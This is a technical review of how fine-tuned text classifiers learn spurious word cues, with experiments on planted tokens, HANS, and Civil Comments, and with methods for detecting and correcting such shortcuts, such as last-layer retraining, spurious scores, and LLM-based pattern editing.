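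The second row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that texts with these words are harder to classify. The model trained on unfiltered reviews did slightly better on texts with "book" or "movie" than on the filtered test set. Comments with "people" may be a little harder, since the model trained on unfiltered comments lost three points on them, but that explains little of the 36-point fall.

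The low scores, which Chew and colleagues describe as random-guess accuracy, more likely came from the model giving nearly the same answer every time. Every comment in the robust test contains "people", so a model that calls all such comments toxic is right only on the toxic ones, which would be about half if the word has no strong association with either label in the unfiltered data. The published averages cannot confirm this because they do not separate errors by label.

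Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and tested it on HANS, a set of examples in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. For example, "The nurse thanked the lawyer" shares all its words with "The lawyer thanked the nurse" but does not follow from it. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and heavy overlap occurs with both. BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 52.4% on HANS, which is near chance. Within HANS, it scored over 97% on the entailments and between 1% and 10% on the three types of non-entailment, evidently because it treated overlap as proof of entailment.

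The 2023 experiment by Chew and colleagues used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, but it still clearly demonstrates the mechanism. Two features of the experiment make the fall in accuracy look larger than it would usually be in practice. The low figures cover only texts that contain a spurious token, and they are compared with biased accuracy, which covers the whole filtered test set, including texts without any of the three words.

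The correlation was also perfect, so the training data contained no example on which following the token led to an error. "Spielberg", which is 92% positive in SST-2, has some counterexamples. Having even a few may matter a great deal. In a simulation of audio and video features, *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) found that longer training reduced reliance on a shortcut when the correlation was 0.95 or less, but increased it when the correlation was perfect. Chew and colleagues also trained models with correlations of 80% and 90%, but they describe only changes in word representations for these models and give no accuracies.

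### How an average hides the fall

A classifier can be at chance on texts with a spurious token and still have a good overall score. If a share *c* of the test texts contains the token, then

overall accuracy = c · (accuracy with the token) + (1 − c) · (accuracy without it)

Suppose 10% of texts contain the token, and accuracy is 50% on those and 95% on the rest. Overall accuracy is then 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 95, or 90.5%. A developer who expected 95% might attribute the 4.5-point drop to slightly harder data. Overall accuracy falls to 50% only when every text contains the token. Grunenwald and colleagues came close to this by inserting cue words throughout each text.

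Average accuracy can also hide the effect of a cue that helps on some texts and hurts on others. Grunenwald and colleagues repeated the actor-name experiment of Eshuijs and colleagues. They associated Morgan Freeman with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism in 5% of the training reviews.

| Version of the test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% |
| Name pointing to the right label | 87.0% |
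| Name pointing to the wrong label | 57.4% |
| All versions together | 73.9% |

The same classifier scored 75.5% on ordinary validation data. The combined figure of 73.9% is only 1.6 points lower, so it does not show that swapping one name for the other changes accuracy by about 30 points.

A similar gap appears on the Civil Comments benchmark, which has no planted words. The BERT classifier that Ravuru and Srivastava trained in 2026 had an average accuracy of 92.6%, but only 59.0% on its worst group. Its average is 77.7% if all 16 groups count equally. RoBERTa scored slightly lower than BERT on its own worst group (55.7%) but much higher on HANS (74.5%). A stronger pretrained model may therefore avoid one shortcut and still do badly on groups affected by another.

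The 59.0% is harder to interpret than Chew and colleagues' scores. Every comment in a group has the same correct label, so 50% is not a natural benchmark. A classifier that ignored the text and called 8% of comments toxic would score about 8% on each toxic group and 92% on each non-toxic one.

BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, wrongly classifying 41% of them as harmless. A classifier that treated "christian" as a sign of toxicity would instead wrongly classify harmless comments as toxic. One possible cause is that BERT saw few toxic examples of any kind. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) attributes most of the imbalance among the 16 groups to this scarcity. Another possible cause is that comments mentioning Christians are toxic less often than those mentioning other groups, so BERT learned to treat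 the word as a sign that a comment is harmless. The error rate alone does not show which cause is responsible.

Another classifier made the kind of errors one would expect if it treated identity words as signs of toxicity. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports that the classifier's lowest accuracy on these data was 44.0%, for non-toxic comments that mention Black people. The classifier labelled the other 56% of these comments toxic.

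### When accuracy stays above chance

Accuracy falls to chance only if the classifier follows the cue on nearly every text. The two-word example includes one exception, where the cue is less reliable than the genuine evidence. Grunenwald and colleagues varied this balance by deliberately mislabeling some training texts before inserting the cue words, which made the genuine words less reliable but left the cue's reliability unchanged. When 20% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped, even a perfect reading of the text matches the training label only 80% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test texts where the cue was always wrong, averaged over different strengths of the correlation.

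| Training labels flipped | Helpful or unhelpful review | Thriller or romance | News topic (four labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 80.7% |
| 10% | 24.8% | 35.0% | 64.5% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| 25% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 30.9% |

The scores of 11.7% and 14.7% reported above come from the setting with 20% of labels flipped. With clean labels, accuracy fell much less, and the news classifier relied little on the inserted word. Sports and business articles have such different vocabularies that the word adds little information.

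A text also usually contains more than one genuine word, and several together can outweigh a stronger spurious one. Suppose that each genuine word predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, that the spurious word did so 95% of the time in training, and that all the words' errors are independent. Two genuine words that agree have a combined log-odds of 2.77, just below the spurious word's 2.94, but three have 4.16. The next table gives the accuracy of the best classifier for the training distribution under these assumptions.

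| Genuine words per text | Training accuracy | Spurious word uninformative | Spurious word right 5% of the time | Genuine words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 75.2% | 53.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 94.2% |

With three genuine words, the classifier predicts against the spurious word only when all three disagree with it. With five, it does so when at least four disagree. Once the spurious word becomes uninformative, relying on it lowers accuracy by 14 points in the first case and 8 in the second, but accuracy stays far above chance. Long reviews should therefore be less affected than single sentences, except that genuine words are often misleading together. A sarcastic reviewer may use "stunning", "superb" and "masterpiece" in the same review, and the three words then provide little more evidence than one.

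Grunenwald and colleagues tested naturally occurring cues by training a classifier to decide which of two professions a short biography described. The classifier could infer gender from names and pronouns. Most people in the training data had the gender more common in their profession, but no one in the test data did. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender competitive with the rest of the text as a predictor. Test accuracy varied widely between pairs of professions, from 8.4% for attorneys and paralegals to 77.3% for rappers and paralegals.

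Attorneys and paralegals do similar work, so their biographies offer few clues besides gender, whereas a rapper's biography is easy to recognise whatever the person's gender. Accuracy averaged 28.3% over the five most similar pairs of professions and 58.4% over the five most different. Similarity did not fully explain the results, because accuracy was lower for rappers and psychologists (39.8%) than for chiropractors and nurses (41.9%), who are much more alike by the researchers' measure. In a single run with six professions, accuracy was 70.6% (chance was 16.7%), and only about a quarter of the predictions followed the gender cue.

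These results also show why a score near 50% needs careful interpretation. The classifier scored 52.7% on rappers and nurses, which is close to chance. Because gender suggested the wrong profession in every test biography, a classifier that always followed it would have scored zero. This one must therefore have predicted against the gender cue in about half the cases.

Models tend to give less weight to a cue that is rare in training. A misleading actor's name lowered accuracy, relative to the original review, by 18.6 points when the names were in 5% of training reviews, 16.0 points at 10%, and 29.1 points at 25%, so the loss didn't rise steadily. When the names were rare, the model still usually relied on the rest of the review.

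Finally, the correlation may persist in the texts classified after training. In the example with one genuine word, following the spurious word is more accurate as long as it is right in more than 80% of the new texts. If it stays right in 95%, a classifier that ignored it would be 15 points less accurate. For a company that sorts reviews from one website, the correlation may last for years.

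## What happens to word representations during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could make a classifier rely on "movie" in two ways. It could change the model's internal vectors so that "movie" resembles a word of criticism, or it could leave good vectors in place but make the classification head weight them badly. Chew and colleagues argue for the first explanation, using the RoBERTa models whose accuracy fell to about 50% on texts with "book", "movie" or "people". Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue for the second. This matters in practice because training a new head takes little compute, while fixing damaged vectors may require training the whole model again.

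### Comparing a word's neighbours

Chew and colleagues feed each of the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary to the model on its own, between the markers for the beginning and end of a text. They average the vectors in the last layer to get one vector per entry, then rank all the other entries by their cosine similarity to a target word:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A word's nearest neighbours roughly indicate how the model represents the word's meaning. The table lists some nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning.

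| Word | Label it goes with in training | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | negative (100%) | film, picture, music | disappointing, flawed, wasted |
| "book" | positive (100%) | cook, store, library | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| "people" | toxic (100%) | women, person, group | idiots, stupidity, coward |
| "Spielberg" | positive (92%) | spiegel, goldberg, iceberg | exquisite, important, remarkable |
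| "Canada" | toxic (94%) | Spain, Australia, Italy | hypocrisy, ridiculous, idiots |

The researchers created the first three correlations by deleting texts. The last two were already in the film reviews and online comments, so the pattern also occurs in unfiltered data. "Spielberg" is weaker evidence that a word loses its meaning, because its original neighbours mostly resemble it in spelling. This suggests that the model's representation of the name alone contained little information about the director.

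Even when "book" and "movie" matched their labels only 80% or 90% of the time, one word still moved towards praise and the other towards criticism. The movement was clearer at 90%. Chew and colleagues show this only in two-dimensional plots, so it is hard to say how much smaller the movement was than with a perfect correlation.

### The spurious score

To put a number on the change, Chew and colleagues define a word's spurious score:

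score = (1/K) · [ |f\*(a₁) − f\*(b₁)| + … + |f\*(aₖ) − f\*(bₖ)| ]

Here *aᵢ* is the word's *i*-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning, *bᵢ* is its *i*-th nearest neighbour after, and *K* is 100. *f\** is the probability that a reference classifier gives to one of the two labels. In the controlled experiments, this classifier was a RoBERTa trained on unfiltered data. If it gives "picture" a 60% probability of being positive and "disappointing" 2%, that pair contributes 58 percentage points.

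| Training data | "film" | "movie" | "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.03 | 67.4 | 28.72 |
| Unfiltered | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.79 |

"Film" is a good control for "movie" because the two words mean nearly the same thing, but the researchers filtered the reviews only by "movie". The comparison between the rows is also convincing, since ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered reviews barely changed the score of "movie".

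The score measures a change in sentiment or toxicity, not a change in meaning. "Film" could have gained 100 new neighbours and still score near zero if the reference classifier rated them like the old ones. The controlled comparison also includes no genuine words, which could get high scores too. Pretrained models often place opposites such as "excellent" and "terrible" close together because they occur in similar sentences, and a good sentiment classifier has to separate them.

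Another difficulty is that anyone with enough unbiased data to train the reference classifier could use that as their classifier instead. For naturally occurring correlations, Chew and colleagues had no such data and used the fine-tuned model itself as the reference. That model may already make the mistake the score is supposed to reveal.

### Whether the changed neighbours cause the errors

Fine-tuning tends to push texts with different labels apart in the last layer, because that layer feeds the classification head. If the model labels the one-word text "movie" negative, the word's vector will probably lie near those of other one-word texts that the model labels negative. Its nearest neighbours may then largely reflect the prediction without explaining it.

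In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all training texts with the same label end up with nearly the same vector. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this after the usual amount of training on four datasets, including two text datasets used to fine-tune BERT. So the last layer normally keeps some information besides the label.

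Giving the model each word alone also leaves out context. A model might place the single word "movie" near "disappointing" but represent it differently in "a wonderful movie". An alternative is to average a word's vectors over many real sentences. Chew and colleagues point out that an earlier study that did this covered only about 2,000 words and needed at least 100,000 sentences, whereas their own method covers the whole vocabulary.

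Their own results show that a classifier can rely on a spurious word without any change in the word's neighbours. In one version, they froze RoBERTa and trained only the head on the filtered reviews. Freezing kept the spurious score at zero, but the head still learned part of the shortcut, and accuracy fell from 89.5% on the filtered test set to 77.3% on unfiltered reviews containing a spurious token.

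Limiting how far the model moved during fine-tuning helped. With one such method, "movie" had a score of 2.28 and the model's accuracy on the unfiltered reviews was 85.7%. With another, the score was 4.83 and the accuracy 91.3%. Both accuracies are far higher than the 53.3% from ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the movement contributes to the errors. But the method with the higher score was also more accurate, so the score is at best a rough guide to how badly a classifier will do.

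Eshuijs and colleagues tested the cause more directly, using words in context. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on reviews in which one actor's name always appeared with a negative label. They ran each test review with a random name in place of the actor's, then ran this version again with some internal values copied from a run with the actor's name. The copied values covered one route through the network, in which an early layer adds information at the name's position and a few attention heads in the last layers carry it to the position where the model predicts the label.

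| Reviews | Random name | Actor's name | Random name with copied values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The copied values reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. The reviews in these runs did not contain the actor's name, so the copied values must have caused the change. This supports the general idea that a spurious word comes to carry information about the label inside the model. It doesn't show that the last-layer neighbours are the right place to look for that information, and a good part of the effect did not pass through the copied values.

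### Good features with bad weights

Kirichenko and colleagues hold that ordinary training usually learns the genuine features well enough and that the fault lies in the weights of the last layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from this view:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard the classification head and freeze the rest of the network.
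3. Collect a small held-out set in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common.
4. Train a new head on the frozen vectors of those examples, using logistic regression.

In practice, they keep all the examples from the smallest group, sample the same number from each of the other groups, and average the heads trained on ten such samples. They also penalise the absolute size of the new head's weights, which tends to give irrelevant features zero weight.

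The original evidence came mostly from images. One network learned to tell land birds from water birds using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network could evidently still recognise birds, although much of that ability may have come from pretraining. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 88.2% on the standard version of this task after training a new head on a network that had never seen the bird dataset.

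Izmailov and colleagues made the same comparison on MultiNLI. Before and after ordinary fine-tuning, they trained one new head to predict the NLI label and another to predict whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| What the new head predicts | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI label, before fine-tuning | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
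| NLI label, after fine-tuning | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation word, before fine-tuning | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation word, after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

Fine-tuning on biased data made both kinds of information easier to read from the last layer, and the genuine kind gained more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that biased fine-tuning mainly destroys meaning. But pretraining mattered a lot. After the same fine-tuning, a BERT model that started from random parameters scored 94.9% for negation but only 45.4% for the label.

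### What the gap in the Amazon test shows

Chew and colleagues tried DFR on their biased models. They retrained the head on either 5% or all of the unfiltered training data, then measured accuracy on unfiltered texts containing a spurious token.

| Model | Amazon reviews | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| The same model with DFR, 5% of unfiltered data | 83.1% | 75.0% |
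| The same model with DFR, all unfiltered data | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Whole model trained on unfiltered data | 95.6% | 82.2% |

They see the remaining gap as evidence that the biased model's representations are faulty. But a new head alone closed 84% of the gap between the first and last rows for reviews, and 87% for comments. So the frozen vectors must still have contained most of the information needed to judge a review that mentions "movie". This evidence suggests that Kirichenko and colleagues are right about most of the error.

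For reviews, a gap of 6.7 points remains, so training a new head on the biased model is no substitute for training the whole model on unbiased data. However, the missing information may not have been destroyed.

The retraining data may not have been ideal, because DFR calls for equal groups and Chew and colleagues used a random sample of unfiltered texts. Reviews with neither spurious word also count towards the new head's average loss, which weakens the pressure to stop relying on those words. Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer works mainly because the held-out data have a better balance of groups, and that it doesn't help if the balance is the same as in training.

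The new head may also fail to use information that the vectors contain. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers that keep the sum of their squared weights small. If *vₖ* measures how strongly such a classifier relies on direction *k* of the vectors, and *λₖ* is the variance of the data in that direction, then the quantity it tries to keep small is

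v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + … + vᵣ²/λᵣ

The penalty for relying on a direction with a variance of 25 is one twenty-fifth of the penalty for relying equally on a direction with a variance of 1. A genuine feature that varies little therefore incurs a large penalty, even if it predicts the label well. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, and Holstege and colleagues found that it can improve DFR. Their analysis does not apply exactly to the absolute-value penalty in the original method.

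The information may also survive in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

The test lacks a useful control, a new head trained on the same unfiltered reviews but on top of the original RoBERTa. If this head scored above 88.9%, biased fine-tuning would have made the last layer worse than it was originally. If it scored lower, fine-tuning would have improved the genuine features, but less than unbiased training does.

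### When ordinary training learns genuine features badly

Kirichenko and colleagues describe an exception to their own claim. They trained networks on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A new head could still recover the genuine feature if the bottom half contained another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it contained a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new head recovered the genuine feature well for all three kinds of image.

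Chew and colleagues' experiment resembles this exception, since their correlations were perfect and judging sentiment is much harder than spotting a word. But unlike the pictures, which all contained a digit, many reviews contain neither "book" nor "movie". This probably helped their models, because the classifier had to learn something about sentiment to get those reviews right.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, give a more general condition. In their simplified model, the label is a number equal to a genuine signal plus noise with variance *g*, and the spurious feature is the label plus noise with variance *s*. The share of weight that ordinary training gives to the genuine feature is

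α = s / (g + s)

If the spurious feature is four times as noisy as the genuine one, α is 0.8. If it is a quarter as noisy, α is 0.2. If a network has combined the two into a single internal feature, 0.2 parts genuine and 0.8 parts spurious, a new head can only rescale that feature. To restore the genuine part to full strength, the head must multiply the feature by five, which also turns the spurious part into 4 parts of noise. Real networks have many internal features, but Ye and colleagues prove that the problem persists in a wider linear network. In their image experiments, when the genuine feature was the noisier one, a new head did worse on the network after ordinary training than on the pretrained network.

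The theorem about XOR patterns supports the same conclusion. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that DFR works by strengthening the hidden units that specialise in the genuine pattern. When the minority group is extremely small, the network has learned very little of that pattern, so DFR has little to strengthen.

### Measuring entanglement

A new head can drop a spurious feature most easily if the network represents it separately from the genuine one. If the same parts of the vector carry both, removing one damages the other. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) measures this in images that combine an everyday object with a digit, using a score that is higher when predictions depend less on the digit. Ordinary training scored 69.9% and DFR 81.6%, so DFR's new head reduced the digit's influence but did not remove it.

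Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure for text. At each layer, Singh fits one linear probe that predicts the task label and another that predicts the shortcut, then takes the absolute cosine between their weight vectors:

entanglement = |cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small language models fine-tuned as classifiers. In one set of film reviews, negative sentences were in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In another, sentences began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" depending on their label. When 99% of the training examples contained the capitalisation shortcut, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% without the shortcut.

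In a further set of runs, the final entanglement was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma when the shortcut was capitalisation, but below 0.01 for both when it was the speaker prefix. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02, so the prefix was essentially separate from sentiment. The probes could still detect the prefix almost perfectly, so a model can represent a shortcut clearly without mixing it into its representation of the task.

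Singh concludes that entanglement predicts harm better than the presence of the shortcut does, but not all the results fit this conclusion. Llama lost 30 points to the speaker prefix in one experiment, twice as much as it lost to word overlap in MultiNLI. In plots of entanglement during training, the prefix is also at roughly 0.1, about level with word overlap and well above the final values of less than 0.01. Many of the probes were fitted on only 100 examples, so their directions are uncertain.

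A cosine of 0.28 is also modest. Removing the shortcut direction from the task direction leaves √(1 − 0.28²), or 96%, of the task direction's length, so a linear head should still be able to separate the two. However, Singh found that penalising entanglement during training raised accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points for both models on both shortcuts, capitalisation and word overlap. Four identical gains are an odd coincidence, and the result needs replication before it can count as strong evidence that entanglement causes the errors.

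## Detecting spurious tokens and testing whether a model uses them

Most of the experiments so far began with a spurious word that the researchers had planted or already suspected. A developer with a new dataset has no such word to start from, and must find out which words correlate with a label and which of them the model depends on. Methods based on word counts, such as the z-test, can find the correlations but can't show which words a model depends on, because two models trained on the same data may use different words. The developer must also decide which of the words are spurious, since a sentiment classifier, for example, should depend on "excellent".

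### Matching sentences that differ in one word

Wang and Culotta start from the words with the largest weights in a word-count classifier. The weights show that the classifier uses these words, but not which ones are spurious. To find out, they use matching, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. For each sentence that contains a given word, they find the sentence in the dataset that has the most similar context but lacks the word. The context is the five words on either side, and similarity is the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two contexts.

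The word's average treatment effect is the average difference in label between the sentences and their matches:

τ = (1/N) · [ (y₁ − y₁\*) + … + (yₙ − yₙ\*) ]

Here *N* is the number of sentences with the word, *yᵢ* is the label of sentence *i* (1 for positive, −1 for negative), and *yᵢ\** is the label of its match. The sentence with "refreshing" is positive and its match with "rare" is negative, so this pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. The sentences with "Spielberg" and "Kevin" are both positive, so that pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

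The estimate is reliable only if the matches are good. If the matches were random sentences from a balanced dataset, their labels would average zero. A word whose sentences are 92% positive would then get an effect of 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84, which is just its correlation with the label. Genuine words can also get estimates that are too low. The closest match for a sentence with "refreshing" might contain "delightful" instead of "rare", and the pair would contribute 0 even though the word matters.

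Wang and Culotta therefore combine the treatment effect with other measurements, such as the average similarity of the matches, the effect among the five closest matches, and the similarity of the closest positive and negative sentences. A second logistic regression, the word classifier, uses all of these to predict whether a word is spurious. For film reviews, words with close matches were more likely to be genuine, and the average similarity of the matches had a larger coefficient (1.3) than the treatment effect (0.8).

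The word classifier must be trained on words that people have labelled as spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta say that 200 to 300 words are enough. They used 264 for the film reviews and 219 for the Kindle reviews, but only 113 and 117 for their two toxicity datasets of online comments and tweets.

Their word classifier ranked spurious words above genuine ones with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82 when the training and test words came from the same dataset. An AUC of 0.66 means that the classifier ranks about one in three pairs of spurious and genuine words wrongly. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other for the same task, the AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74, so a developer may not need to label new words for every dataset. Many errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

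Next, they deleted words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious, and tested it on majority and minority groups.

| Dataset | Measure | Largest gain on the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | AUC | about 0.20 |
| Kindle reviews | AUC | about 0.30 |
| Toxic comments | accuracy | about 20 points |
| Toxic tweets | accuracy | about 30 points |

On both review datasets, the majority group's AUC fell by about 0.20. Because this group was larger, performance on the two groups combined gradually declined.

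The gains on toxicity are weaker evidence than they look. Wang and Culotta considered only words that predict "toxic", so the minority group in that dataset contains only harmless comments. Deleting any of these words, even a genuine one, makes the classifier less likely to flag those comments. The film reviews are a better test because they include spurious words for both labels, and deleting words in the word classifier's order worked much better on them than deleting words at random.

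Restricting classifiers to a ready-made list of sentiment words, instead of using the word classifier, lowered their scores by 0.05 to 0.20, partly because the list lacked words that matter only in some datasets. For example, "typo" is a bad sign in a review of a Kindle book.

### Comparing important words across datasets

For neural networks, which have no word weights to rank, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use three steps that need no hand-labelled words:

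1. They rank words by how much attention a fine-tuned BERT gives them when it computes the vector for the classification head. The ranking also takes the model's confidence into account and penalises rare words.
2. They run the same model on a second dataset for the same task and look for words that are important in only one of the two. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
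3. They replace each remaining word with near-synonyms and keep it as a suspect only if the model's accuracy changes enough.

The synonym test is meant for words like "delicious", which is genuine but rare outside restaurant reviews. If a model has learned what "delicious" means, replacing it with a synonym should make little difference. In one kitchen review, by contrast, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive. The test can mistake a genuine word for a spurious one if the model handles a rare synonym badly, and it can miss a spurious word if the synonym has the same spurious association.

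To evaluate the method, Wang and colleagues showed each flagged word and example sentences to three crowdworkers and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. Precision is the share of flagged words that the crowdworkers judged spurious.

| Steps completed | SST-2, top 10 | SST-2, top 50 | Yelp, top 10 | Yelp, top 50 | Amazon kitchen, top 10 | Amazon kitchen, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
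| Attention ranking | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Comparison of datasets | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synonym test | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synonym test accounts for most of the improvement on SST-2. The perfect scores on kitchen products come from words such as "utensils" and the brand names "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex", which are obviously irrelevant to sentiment.

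This kind of precision does not measure whether the model depends on the flagged words, since a list of randomly chosen nouns would also score close to 1.00. Precision also does not show how many spurious words a method misses, which is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of them.

Wang and colleagues had such a list in one experiment, where they trained BERT to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. The training data contained few female surgeons and few male physicians of other kinds, so gendered words such as "she" and "mr." were known shortcuts. The method's top ten words included six of the 12 gendered words on the list, and its top 50 included nine. This is better evidence than the crowdworkers' judgements, although gendered words are easy to find because they are very common in biographies.

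The method also requires a second dataset without the same correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such a dataset rarely exists when the correlations come from a shared way of collecting labels. For instance, SNLI and MultiNLI both associate negation with contradiction, so comparing them would make "nobody" look like a genuine sign of contradiction.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention is also an uncertain guide to what a model uses. They got similar precision with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each word's contribution from the model's gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues developed a more selective measure from their experiments with planted actors' names. It counts only the attention heads whose activity directly changes the prediction, and it separated the planted names from other words better than the existing methods they tried. They also found that the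 model starts to form its prediction before it has processed the whole review.

### Precision of the spurious score

The spurious score compares the sentiment or toxicity of a word's neighbours before and after fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues calculated it for every token in the vocabulary, without a second dataset or labelled words, and had people check the highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | Dataset | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
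|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious score | SST-2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Comparison across datasets | SST-2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Spurious score | Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Spurious score | Civil Comments | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Among the top ten tokens on SST-2, one method got six right and the other got four. Two methods that are each right half the time would differ by at least two words in about half of such comparisons. The difference among the top 50 is harder to attribute to chance, but the two papers used different models and separate human judgements. Chew and colleagues describe the precision as similar and consider the main advantage of their score to be that it needs less data.

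Roughly half of the flagged tokens were false alarms, so a developer would still have to check the list by hand. The verified tokens include "not" and "problem" on SST-2, and "flashy" and "average" on Amazon reviews. Deleting them all would remove some genuine evidence, since "not" can reverse a verdict and "average" is often mild criticism.

### Testing a model with edited texts

UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava, treats the two questions separately. It first looks for patterns that correlate with a label and then edits texts to test whether a model depends on them. On MultiNLI the procedure was as follows:

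1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. This produced 625 candidates.
2. **Cleaning up.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o repairs the errors. After the removal of duplicates and unusable code, 172 patterns remained.
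3. **Statistical filtering.** A statistical test finds the patterns associated with a label, with a correction for running hundreds of tests at once. Each pattern must then pass again on held-out examples. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.
4. **Screening the model.** They take examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. If the model predicts the suggested label unusually often on these, the pattern goes on to the next stage.
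5. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the intended answer.

The last step is to measure how much the edit changes the model's probability for the label that the pattern suggests:

Δp = P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)

If the probability of contradiction falls from 0.80 to 0.72, Δp is −0.08, or −8 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the average shift is below −3 points and significant at the 1% level. They repeated the test on three training runs of each model. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

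| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both models |
| They share over half the words of the shorter one | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | both models |
| They share over 40% of all their words | entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both models |
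| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one of the two | contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | both models |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both models |
| "All" or similar in one, "none" or similar in the other | contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
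| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither model |

The test confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Most of the nine fall into two related groups, with three that are versions of word overlap and five that involve negation or words such as "always". GPT-4o removes all the patterns in an example at once, so the test doesn't separate their effects. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each shift as an upper limit on what its pattern contributes.

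One of their examples shows how hard it is to remove a single feature. The premise says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The hypothesis says that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o rewrote the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot" take the form because the style "is unknown". The edit removed four patterns and passed the check for negation words, because the list in the code includes "can't" but not "cannot". But the new hypothesis is still a negation, so a model that responds to negation in general might barely react to the edit.

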